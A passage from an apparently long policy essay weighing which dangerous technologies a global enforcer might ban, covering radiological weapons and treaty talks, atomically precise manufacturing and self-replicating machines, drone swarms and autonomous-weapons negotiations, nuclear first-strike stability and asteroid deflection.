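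Securing radioactive material is the most direct way to prevent a dirty bomb. Hospitals and companies use it to treat cancer, sterilize instruments and inspect welds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and state regulators oversee more than 22,000 licenses for such uses, though the vast majority of the material would be useless in a dirty bomb. From 2013 through 2023, the NRC recorded 4,356 incidents involving nuclear materials, including losses and thefts. It says most of the missing material is found quickly.

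American agencies disagree about how much security is enough because they measure the danger differently. GAO found that the NRC bases its rules on deaths and direct health effects, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) also weighs economic damage heavily. GAO wants the NRC to consider economic damage too, and to extend central tracking and stricter license checks to smaller quantities. In 2024 the NRC confirmed that it had stopped nearly all work on these proposals. GAO's case is persuasive, since nearly all the harm in Sandia's estimates comes from evacuation and lost use of property.

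Replacing the material is even safer than guarding it. Hospitals and universities use cesium irradiators to treat blood and do research, and the NNSA helps pay for alternatives that contain no radioactive material. It has removed 355 irradiators, according to a GAO count reported by HSToday. The NNSA and a US defense agency have also removed a high-risk source from Guatemala, according to NNSA (2026).

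If these measures fail, defenders can still limit the damage. Many emergency crews already carry radiation detectors. In Goiânia a helicopter surveyed 67 square kilometers in two days and found only one minor contaminated spot that teams on the ground had missed. Workers cleaned houses with vacuum cleaners and high-pressure water, and doctors gave patients a drug that helps the body get rid of cesium. Governments could make a future clean-up cheaper by agreeing on sensible radiation limits before an attack, when political pressure is lower.

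### The slow work on a treaty

Governments have discussed banning radiological weapons for decades. In 1948 a United Nations commission included radioactive weapons in its definition of weapons of mass destruction, and in 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban them. The talks stalled in the 1980s, partly over whether the treaty should also forbid attacks on nuclear power plants.

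The United States revived the idea in 2023. Its resolution called on states not to use, develop, produce or stockpile radiological weapons, but the treaty it wanted governments to negotiate would ban only their use. Supporters thought a narrow treaty would be easier to agree on. Iran wanted the treaty to cover development, production and stockpiling too. The General Assembly's disarmament committee rejected Iran's amendments and approved the resolution by 159 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*.

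Egypt abstained. Its representative said there was no agreed definition of a radiological weapon, no known case of military use, and no reason to treat the harm as comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. He also found it hard to support such a ban while nuclear powers refused to ban the use of nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia, which also abstained, wanted to be sure a treaty would not restrict peaceful technology.

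The resolution sent the matter to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so one country can block negotiations. The European Union's *EU Statement* to the Conference calls the Conference's thirty-year failure to carry out its negotiating mandate "untenable". In 2022 one subsidiary body had to cover radiological weapons along with several other subjects, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The weapons are still on the Conference's *Agenda for the 2026 session* (2026), but none of the 63 drafts in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) is about them.

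A treaty would still be worth having because it would strengthen the norm among states against these weapons. The 2005 Nuclear Terrorism Convention already addresses private groups by requiring its members to criminalize possessing radioactive material with intent to cause death or serious damage.

### The case for listing them anyway

A dirty bomb could do harm beyond the deaths it causes. Fear could fill hospitals with people who had no contamination, much as 112,000 people were examined in Goiânia. A group could also extort a government by threatening to make a city center unusable. Sandia National Laboratories found that an attack could disrupt an area for a decade or longer. Banning dirty bombs might seem to have no downside, since nobody has a legitimate use for them.

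These harms are real but limited, and they depend partly on how people respond. Clear information and quick testing can reduce panic, while grouping dirty bombs with civilization-ending weapons might increase it. Extortion does not require radiation, since a group could also threaten a dam or a chemical plant. Losing a city center would severely harm one country, but the world economy has absorbed larger losses. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage in 2005, four times Sandia's estimate for the larger attack.

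To uphold the ban, the enforcer would also have to watch hospitals, laboratories and factories in every country for signs of bad intent, because honest users there need radioactive materials. National regulators can do most of that work, and an occasional failure would not threaten civilization.

The biggest worry is that a dirty bomb, like a smuggled nuclear bomb, could start a war between nuclear states. Better methods of tracing radioactive material would reduce that danger, but a bombing with ordinary explosives could also start such a war, and the nuclear arsenals would cause most of the deaths.

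## Atomically precise manufacturing and self-replicating machines

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would build products by positioning molecules precisely. Its advocates expect it to make almost anything cheaply, including medical devices, spacecraft and weapons. Unlike dirty bombs, which are feasible but too weak, APM might be powerful enough to devastate civilization, though nobody knows whether it is feasible. Because APM could have so many uses, the world could lose far more by banning it than by banning mirror bacteria.

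### How a molecular factory would work

The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build a vast range of structures, including copies of themselves. According to Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organization that interviewed him, his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) makes a more conservative argument. The book describes factories small enough to fit on a desktop.

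Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. In Drexler's factory, a tiny arm would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that a bond formed only there. This is called positional assembly, or mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would carry the finished parts to larger arms, which would join them into larger and larger parts until the product was big enough to pick up.

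The factory would be fast because a moving part made a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often. Drexler designed an arm of about 4 million atoms that could place a million molecules a second. Allowing for all the other equipment, he calculated that a factory could make its own weight in products in about 1,000 seconds, and those products could include more factories.

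Drexler's essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* lists what he expects from atomically precise manufacturing. Doctors could treat disease cell by cell, and spacecraft could become at least ten times lighter and cheaper. Cheap solar power and carbon capture could return the atmosphere to normal within decades, and computers could greatly outperform today's. These forecasts are based on physics, since nobody has built even one of the arms.

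### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought such machines were impossible. He and Drexler exchanged open letters in 2003, which Chemical & Engineering News published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He said a machine has to position only each molecule, because the atoms in it are already bonded together.

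Smalley then argued instead that enzymes, the proteins that carry out reactions in living cells, do precise chemistry but work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He asked Drexler what kind of chemistry could be as precise without water. Drexler replied that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that positioning the molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions. In the last letter, Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

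*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review for the US government, found that Drexler's calculations used accepted science but that experiments had not tested many of the key ideas. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the factories he proposed. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which have since reached space, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

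### Where the science stands

The best experiments so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its researchers stand single molecules upright on a surface and lower a flat silicon chip onto one of them. When they pull the chip away, the molecule has either left some of its atoms on the chip or taken an atom from it.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. The basic step worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. They made an X from nine pairs and bonded one pair onto another to make a chain of four atoms. They did all of this at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

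A month later, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, showed how much the tool's design matters. On bare silicon, their first tool left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. After they changed one atom in the core and shortened the tool's legs, the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero.

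These results contradict Smalley's claim that mechanical motion in a vacuum cannot control chemistry. He was right that pushing molecules together often gives the wrong reaction, but better tools and a better-prepared surface largely solved that problem. Still, only a few reactions have been controlled this way, mainly adding carbon pairs and removing atoms of silicon or hydrogen.

Errors also accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

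p^n

If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, a ten-step structure comes out right about 48 percent of the time, and a hundred-step structure less than 0.1 percent. To have an even chance of building Drexler's 4-million-atom arm two atoms at a time, a machine would have to fail no more than about once in 3 million steps. Even the perfect record of 163 attempts is consistent with a failure rate of about 2 percent. Correcting errors along the way would help, and Blue and colleagues removed stray atoms with the same tool.

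The gap in scale is even larger. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one probe placing a pair of atoms every second would need roughly 800 trillion years to assemble it. In *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025) foresee a series of ever smaller assemblers that ends with huge numbers of nanoscale machines working in parallel, but nobody has built the first assembler in the series.

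Drexler expects progress to come through proteins. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins to serve as the first molecular machines, but protein design proved very difficult. AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, have removed that obstacle, and he writes that the path is open after 40 disappointing years. He adds that the chain of developments still to come "remains long", with several generations of materials and devices between today's proteins and a factory. He expects the pace to depend mainly on design, and therefore on AI. If AI does compress a century of progress into a decade, these developments might come quickly, although the experiments would still take time.

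### Runaway replication

*Engines of Creation* also introduced the best-known danger, the "gray goo" scenario. Drexler warned that tough, tiny machines able to feed and copy themselves in the open could outcompete bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

Robert Freitas, who is also a co-author of both CBN papers, worked out how fast it could happen in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). He began by ignoring every physical limit except the supply of carbon:

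M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

M₀ is the mass of the first replicator, and τ is the time it takes to build its own mass. Freitas thought a replicator would need at least 70 million atoms and would take about 100 seconds to build its own mass. The carbon in living things could supply about 10¹⁵ kg of replicators, and with these values the formula gives that mass after just over two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they can eat only certain foods.

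Heat makes this speed implausible. Freitas assumed that the replicators would give off 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram they processed, or about 5 × 10²³ joules for the whole biosphere. The Earth can lose that heat only by getting warmer and radiating more into space, so

shortest time = heat released / (heat radiated at a given temperature − heat received from the Sun)

At 4°C above the model's normal temperature, the Earth would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it received from the Sun. The conversion would then take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet more, and above 100°C they would boil the water in their food. The last column of the table shows how the times change if the replicators waste a thousandth as much energy.

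| Average surface temperature | Shortest time at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest time at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C above normal) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that satellites could detect the heat from fast-spreading replicators in time for defenders to respond. Replicators slow enough to escape satellite detection would take many years to destroy the biosphere, and they would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of it a year to outpace regrowth. Inspectors could find them by sampling soil, water and air.

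That conclusion depends on Freitas's assumption of 100 MJ. Drexler has suggested that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. Freitas knew of no design that came close, and living things use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so his assumption is reasonable for early machines. It is much less reassuring for an arrangement meant to last for centuries, because AI systems could keep improving the designs in that time.

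Two of his other scenarios leave defenders less time. In one, replicators float in the air, live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and eventually block out the Sun. They would need only about 3.5 hours to go from blocking 1 percent of sunlight, which instruments can detect, to nearly all of it. Detecting them at a hundred-millionth of their final mass would give defenders about 14 hours. Freitas's proposed clean-up, a fleet of tiny robots carrying nets, would take about a day to sweep the atmosphere once. But a few dark days might not devastate civilization, and the replicators' growth would slow once they shaded each other.

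In the other scenario, an attacker lets replicators multiply quietly before ordering them to destroy living things. Freitas admits that once the attack began, defenders would keep only one of their main advantages, their advance preparation.

All of this assumes that somebody can build such a machine. Freitas thought one that could digest all kinds of living matter was highly unlikely to arise by accident. Open Philanthropy agrees that it would take deliberate design, and is highly uncertain whether it is possible. Simpler replicators might come first. Freitas saw the highest near-term risk in machines that consume one uniform material, such as the asphalt in roads, so a ban would have to cover these as well as machines that consume living matter.

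### Factories that cannot live in the wild

In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. Drexler (2004) summarizes the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient. A free-living replicator would have to find food, digest it, gather energy and carry its own instructions, all inside a body smaller than a cell. A factory can get purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. It could still make parts for another factory, but neither factory could survive in the wild, just as a lathe that makes parts for lathes cannot.

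*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes two design rules that would keep a self-copying system dependent on its owners. Under the "broadcast architecture", the machines store no complete plan and receive instructions from an outside computer. Under the "vitamin architecture", they need parts or energy that they cannot make or find. In one proposed system, robotic arms build more arms in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but stop if anyone cuts off the power, the signals or the supply of parts.

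The argument works well for accidents, since no manufacturer would have a commercial reason to build the dangerous design and an enforcer could ban it without banning APM. The argument is weaker when someone wants to build a free-living replicator, because they could use an unrestricted factory to make one, and a capable AI might help with the engineering. The difficulty of the design would protect the world for a while, as the difficulty of engineering pathogens has, but probably not forever.

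### Cheap weapons from ordinary factories

A factory could also be dangerous without making replicators. At Drexler's estimated speed, a one-kilogram factory could produce 86 kg of goods a day. If its owner first used it and its copies to make more factories, there could be a thousand in under three hours. A small group could then produce weapons in quantities that only a government can afford today, including drones and types of weapon that nobody has thought of yet.

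Physical limits would slow this down. At 100 MJ per kilogram of product, a one-kilogram factory running at full speed would use about 100 kilowatts, more than an ordinary house can draw. A thousand such factories would need a power station. APM rearranges atoms but cannot turn one element into another, so it could not make uranium-235 or plutonium from common materials. A bomb-maker would still need tonnes of natural uranium or a stolen supply of fissile material.

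APM would, however, weaken any control that depends on machines being scarce. If anyone could print enrichment equipment or a DNA synthesizer, restricting sales of those machines would achieve little. How dangerous an APM factory is therefore depends largely on which weapons it can make and whether defenders can stop them.

Governments would be tempted to develop molecular manufacturing before their rivals did. In his letters to Smalley, Drexler wrote that failing to develop it in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament. A country that suspected a rival of being weeks away from a self-expanding weapons industry might attack before the rival could build it. An enforcer strong enough to prevent invasions would weaken the motives both to race and to attack early.

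### Active shields

Drexler's defensive alternative in *Engines of Creation* is the "active shield", an automated system of molecular machines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Freitas's calculations suggest that such a shield might include two fleets of robots. One, for cleaning the air, would weigh about 88,000 tonnes and be spread over a million launch sites, roughly one for every town. The other would enter and inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. It would need around 10²¹ robots, with a total volume of only 1,000 cubic meters, and would use about 0.1 percent of the power that people generated in 2000. Neither fleet would copy itself, so a malfunction could not spread through replication.

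A shield like this would itself be one of the most powerful systems ever built. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected in 2000 that it could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. A single mistake might kill one cell, but a shield that misidentified a harmless species could wipe it out worldwide. Anyone who took control of machines inside every living cell could also threaten everyone at once. In a 2004 essay for Nanotechnology Now, a novelist who had written about nanotechnology called Drexler's shields "seemingly suicidal", but admitted that at first he had no viable alternative. He eventually devised one, which he described as only somewhat less insane.

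The objection is strongest against a permanent shield inside living things. Heat-sensing satellites, air samplers and a fleet kept on the ground until needed would give an enforcer much less power over people. They would also protect less well against replicators that spread quickly or multiply in hiding.

### Three possible entries on the list

The broadest option is to ban APM outright. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) reports that Joy proposed that humanity "relinquish" nanotechnology along with other dangerous fields, and that the watchdog group ETC called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety issues were resolved. Freitas and Merkle reply that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups that might otherwise build defenses. The first claim is much weaker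 if an enforcer has worldwide reach. The enforcer could also develop defenses itself, but it would then be the only owner of the technology.

An outright ban could do enormous harm. About 60 million people die each year, mostly from disease. If APM could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a ban would result in 600,000 more deaths a year. To make up for that, it would have to take 0.05 percentage points off the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 1.2 billion people. The world would also give up cheaper clean energy and perhaps the end of most material poverty. The loss is smaller if other technologies can deliver much the same benefits, and Drexler himself thinks AI-driven advances in robotics and production will have broadly similar effects. But a ban would do harm long before any APM factory existed, because the research leading to APM overlaps with protein design for medicine and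 work on computer chips.

Banning only free-living replicators would sacrifice very little. If Phoenix and Drexler are right, people would still have medicine, energy and ordinary goods, because factories can make all of them more efficiently. The ban might rule out a few specialized uses, such as machines that clean up pollution by multiplying in it. Freitas proposed something similar in 2000, an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves. He would have exempted computer simulations, and he left biological organisms to separate rules. Such a ban would do nothing about weapons. It would also be hard to enforce in a world full of unrestricted factories, since a violator could build the forbidden machine in a garage and release it the same day.

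The third possibility is to license the factories and build limits into them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes such a system in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*. Researchers could run any small experiment inside sealed laboratories, but only approved products could be built outside them. Patients would still get molecular medicine and households cheap goods, with some delay while regulators checked new designs.

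Licensing would have to be unusually reliable, because one unlocked factory could make more unlocked factories. If the world had a billion factories and owners unlocked one in a million each year, there would be a thousand unlocked factories after the first year, even if none of them made copies. Household factories should therefore be unable to make other factories, which would leave that ability to a few guarded plants. An attacker might still make harmless-looking parts on several machines and assemble them by hand, much as someone could order a virus's DNA in pieces.

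The regulator would also gain great power, since deciding what factories may make would come close to deciding what people may own. The Foresight Institute warns that cheap manufacturing also makes surveillance cheaper, and that the people who carry out surveillance are poorly supervised. A short list of forbidden products would leave people much freer than a list of permitted ones, but it would miss weapons that nobody had foreseen.

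A ban on free-living replicators can begin now, because no industry depends on them. Factory licensing can wait until somebody is close to building a working factory, but it has to be in force before the first one runs, because its owner could have thousands more within a day.

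## Drone swarms and technologies that reward striking first

Drone swarms and first-strike technologies are dangerous mainly in the hands of governments. A cult could kill a crowd with a few hundred drones, but killing hundreds of millions of people would require producing drones on an industrial scale. Only a country whose rival has weapons to destroy would have reason to launch a disarming first strike.

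### One drone per person

Engineers can already build winged drones the size of a bumblebee. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a receiver, circuits, a battery, motors and a payload of explosives or poison could fit into something the size of a large beetle. They calculate that one such drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. However, they allow each drone a box of 4 × 4 × 2 cm and mistakenly count it as 16 cubic centimeters instead of 32. At the correct size, the drones would still fit, but only just, since 8.2 billion boxes take up about 262,000 cubic meters, almost exactly the volume of the hangar they chose.

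They infer that someone could build such a force quickly and secretly, but the hangar shows only that the drones would be easy to store. The world makes about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and at that rate 8.2 billion drones would take nearly seven years to build. Hiding an industry of that size would be hard today, though easier if AI and robots made manufacturing much faster.

Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, is growing in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, at roughly $500 each. President Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. RUSI, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that drones caused 60 to 70 percent of Russia's equipment losses, but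 it also estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets.

The number of drones needed to kill 15 percent of humanity is

drones needed = 1.2 billion / share of drones that kill someone

The table compares today's drones with a hypothetical insect-sized model. The shares that kill and the future price are illustrative.

| Type | Price | Share that kill | Drones needed | Total cost |
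|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's attack drone | $500 | 5% | 24 billion | $12 trillion |
| Future insect-sized drone | $20 | 50% | 2.4 billion | $48 billion |

A country making 5 million of today's drones a year would need 4,800 years to make enough. A force of insect-sized drones would cost less than 2 percent of the world's annual military spending, which a large state could afford. The state would still have to get the drones close to their victims in thousands of cities, because batteries that small last only minutes.

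Individuals are much further from the threshold. If all 8,200 members of the apocalyptic residual took part, each would have to spend $6 million on about 300,000 of the future drones. Cheap molecular factories could put that many drones within an individual's reach, but the enforcer would then need to control the factories rather than the drones.

Drones also have two advantages over pathogens for a government: they don't infect the side that uses them, and software can select victims by face or location. A government could use them against a minority or a protest movement without endangering its own supporters. Such a massacre could be one of the worst crimes in history even if it fell far below the threshold for civilizational devastation.

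### How well defenses work

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defense against drone swarms might eventually gain the advantage if both sides kept investing. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that building and operating a swarm is currently much cheaper than protecting against one. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, while the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000.

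Cheaper defenses had begun to close that gap by the start of 2026. Ukraine was using interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Israel's army received its first operational Iron Beam laser in December 2025, and each shot costs a few dollars in electricity. In an August 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus disabled 49 small drones with a single microwave pulse. Microwave weapons are especially promising against swarms because the cost of using them barely rises with the number of attackers. But a company's demonstration is weak evidence of how a weapon would perform in war, and lasers and microwaves protect only the area around them. Jamming, the cheapest defense, fails against drones that trail a fiber-optic cable or choose their own targets.

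After the 2017 campaign film *Slaughterbots* showed tiny drones killing students, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a debate about swarms of insect-sized drones. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, argued that governments would develop countermeasures and that even chicken wire would stop drones that small. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had helped make the film, replied with several colleagues that these weapons are dangerous because a few people could launch a million of them without needing a human pilot for each one.

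Closed doors and window screens already protect most people for part of the day, and a tiny battery gives a drone little time to wait for someone to come out. But people have to go outside eventually, later drones might land and recharge, and many poor families live in homes that cannot keep out a mosquito. Still, a drone attack does not grow by itself as an epidemic does, so partial protection saves a proportionate number of lives. There is no obvious physical reason why defense must fail permanently.

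### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step toward treaty talks.

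The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to a preparatory meeting a few days later. The text took 30 days of formal sessions over three years, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It affirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons, requires human judgment and control, and covers ways to reduce risks and hold people accountable. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take.

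The review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates from more than 120 countries, in a video message, to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (UN News, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of such an agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

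However, the CCW decides by consensus. The 128 parties agreed on November 21 to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from Russia and the United States left open whether any future measures would be binding.

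Even a binding treaty might do little about drone swarms. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next stage should be to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they only regulate. Those laws already forbid massacring civilians, but set no limit on how many lawful drones a country may own.

A strict rule on human control could matter more, because a large attack would then need many people. If an operator had to guide each drone for ten minutes, 2.4 billion attacks would take 400 million hours, or a year's full-time work for 200,000 people. Many of them might refuse or warn somebody. The rule would lose most of this value if one person could approve a million targets at once, and under Russia's proposal a government could call that human control. A government could also update the drones' software to let them attack without operators, so an enforcer could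 not rely on the rule alone.

### Safe first strikes

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to hit back after an attack, known as second-strike capability. If a first strike could destroy that ability, even governments that wanted peace would have a reason to attack. Bostrom calls this vulnerability "safe first strike". The danger arises when ordinary motives, such as fear of being hit first, are enough to make a government attack. He observes that a handful of nuclear powers would not be very alarming if only one actor in a million would ever launch.

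A simple calculation shows how technology changes this fear. Let A be the damage a country expects if it attacks first, B the damage if its rival does, and p the chance that the rival is about to attack. Waiting has an expected cost of p × B, and attacking costs A, so attacking looks better when

p > A / B

Suppose B is 100 million deaths. If the rival's second-strike force is secure, attacking first might still lead to 90 million deaths, and a government would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming. If a first strike would destroy nearly all the rival's weapons, A might fall to 5 million, and the government would have to be only just over 5 percent sure. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear adds to the other's. The model does not include leaders' moral objections to killing millions of foreigners.

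The United States was much more willing to consider striking first in a crisis before both superpowers acquired reasonably secure second-strike forces in the mid-1960s. Submarines did the most to make these forces secure, because planners thought it practically impossible to find and sink them all at once. The alternatives were worse. For a time, the United States kept some nuclear bombers in the air at all times, but this was expensive and raised the risk of accidents. Mobile launchers on roads are harder to hit than silos, but the Soviet Union did not deploy them until 1985.

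Bostrom then imagines slightly different technology, with which submarines would be easy to track, one nuclear explosion would destroy other warheads over a wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. The side that struck first might then survive almost unharmed, or believe that it would. He adds that aggression would be even more tempting if new technology made captured land or resources much more valuable.

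### How close AI brings a disarming strike

An attacker has to find nearly all of its targets at the same moment. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all five only 59 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance against each, that rises to 95 percent. One surviving submarine might carry 80 warheads, and a missile defense that stopped 95 percent of them would still let through four on average.

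The calculation also shows why tracking and missile defense are more dangerous together. A defense that could never stop a full attack might intercept the few missiles left after a first strike.

Experts disagree about whether submarines will remain hard to find. Researchers at the Australian National University judged in 2020 that the oceans would probably become "transparent" by the 2050s, as sensors multiplied and software got better at combining their data. Owen Cote, a submarine warfare specialist at MIT, had been skeptical of such claims a year earlier. Seawater blocks light and radio waves within short distances, so detection relies mostly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI can extract more from a faint signal, but it cannot recover one lost in background noise. It can also help submarines hide, for instance by controlling decoys that sound like them.

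Missile defense costs more than the missiles it is meant to stop. A 2025 American Physical Society study estimated that stopping ten North Korean missiles soon after launch would take roughly 16,000 interceptors in orbit, or 1,600 for each additional missile, because only a few would be within reach at any moment. A huge expansion of industry could make that many interceptors affordable, but it could also produce more missiles.

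A cyberattack might disable the systems that detect an attack or transmit launch orders without damaging the weapons. Nuclear powers have some crude protection against this. For example, British submarines carry a safe with handwritten letters from the prime minister, which hackers can't alter, giving instructions in case the government no longer exists.

The most alarming recent assessment is *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They argue that AI could find ways to stop the United States from responding to an attack, and find them faster than the country can adapt its weapons. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade.

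They expect countries to run huge numbers of cheap AI attempts at problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as code-breaking. They count new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among these problems. That seems doubtful, because a navy has to test a submarine detector at sea, in different waters and seasons, while a computer can check a code-breaking method in seconds.

Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority, but they warn that a country that made one would keep it secret. In August 2025, however, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that it would be hard to make a disarming strike reliable even with very capable AI, because an attacker would need near certainty of destroying submarines and mobile launchers, and could not rehearse the strike against them.

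The skeptics have the better argument for now, because deterrence requires only that the attacker doubt it would succeed. But parts of an arsenal may already be more exposed. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks near Russian air bases and damaged or destroyed bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. The raid showed that cheap drones can destroy strategic weapons parked in the open, though it did not threaten Russia's submarines or most of its missiles.

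### When defense threatens the other side

Missile defense is hard to classify under differential technological development because it can be both protective and dangerous. It can save a city from a terrorist's missile or an accidental launch, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could also let a nuclear-armed state attack without fear of retaliation. A rival that saw this coming might strike before the defense was ready.

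The United States and the Soviet Union took this problem seriously enough to restrict missile defenses. Their 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty is the best precedent for banning a defensive technology, but it made sense only while both countries had large arsenals. If the world had only ten missiles, a good defense would make cheating much less useful.

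Sensors cause a similar difficulty, because the underwater microphones and drones that track submarines also track whales, earthquakes and ocean temperatures. An enforcer that limited nuclear arsenals would also have to know where the submarines were, and if that information leaked to one country, it could make a first strike possible.

Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including weapons that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. They admit that this could start a destabilizing arms race. Their approach would also create another problem for a list of banned technologies, because it would multiply the weapons that an enforcer is supposed to limit.

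A rule that permits "defensive" technology and bans "offensive" technology would give no clear answer in these cases. Whether a system rewards striking first depends on who has it, how many weapons the other side has, and whether both sides get it together. An enforcer could introduce missile defense everywhere at once, or run it itself, but a permanent ban on one kind of machine would apply regardless of these conditions.

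### Asteroid deflection

In *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so someone who wanted to cause an impact would have many to choose from. Given human history, they thought misuse might be a greater danger than natural impacts. They recommended searching for asteroids first and building a deflection system only if one was needed.

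The natural risk from asteroids is small. An asteroid a kilometer wide, which could cause a worldwide famine, hits Earth about once in 500,000 years. Astronomers have found roughly 95 percent of the asteroids this size that come near Earth, and none is on course to hit it in the next century. The undiscovered ones leave a risk of about one in 10 million a year. A permanent deflection system would do more harm than good if the yearly chance of somebody using it to cause a similar disaster were higher than that.

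Critics reply that an asteroid would be a bad weapon because it would take years to arrive, astronomers everywhere could watch it coming, and other countries might deflect it again. A government with the rockets and explosives to redirect an asteroid would already have faster ways to destroy an enemy. Present technology is also far too weak. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 meters wide, and changed its speed by less than 3 millimeters a second. The same impact would move an asteroid a kilometer wide by less than 10 kilometers over a decade, a tiny fraction of Earth's radius of about 6,400 kilometers.

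These replies work better against governments than against a doomsday cult, which would not mind waiting. But a cult could not run a large space program unnoticed, so asteroid deflection doesn't need a ban today. If space travel became cheap, an enforcer could control the strongest systems itself and track every object that changed course unexpectedly.

### Whether an enforcer needs separate entries

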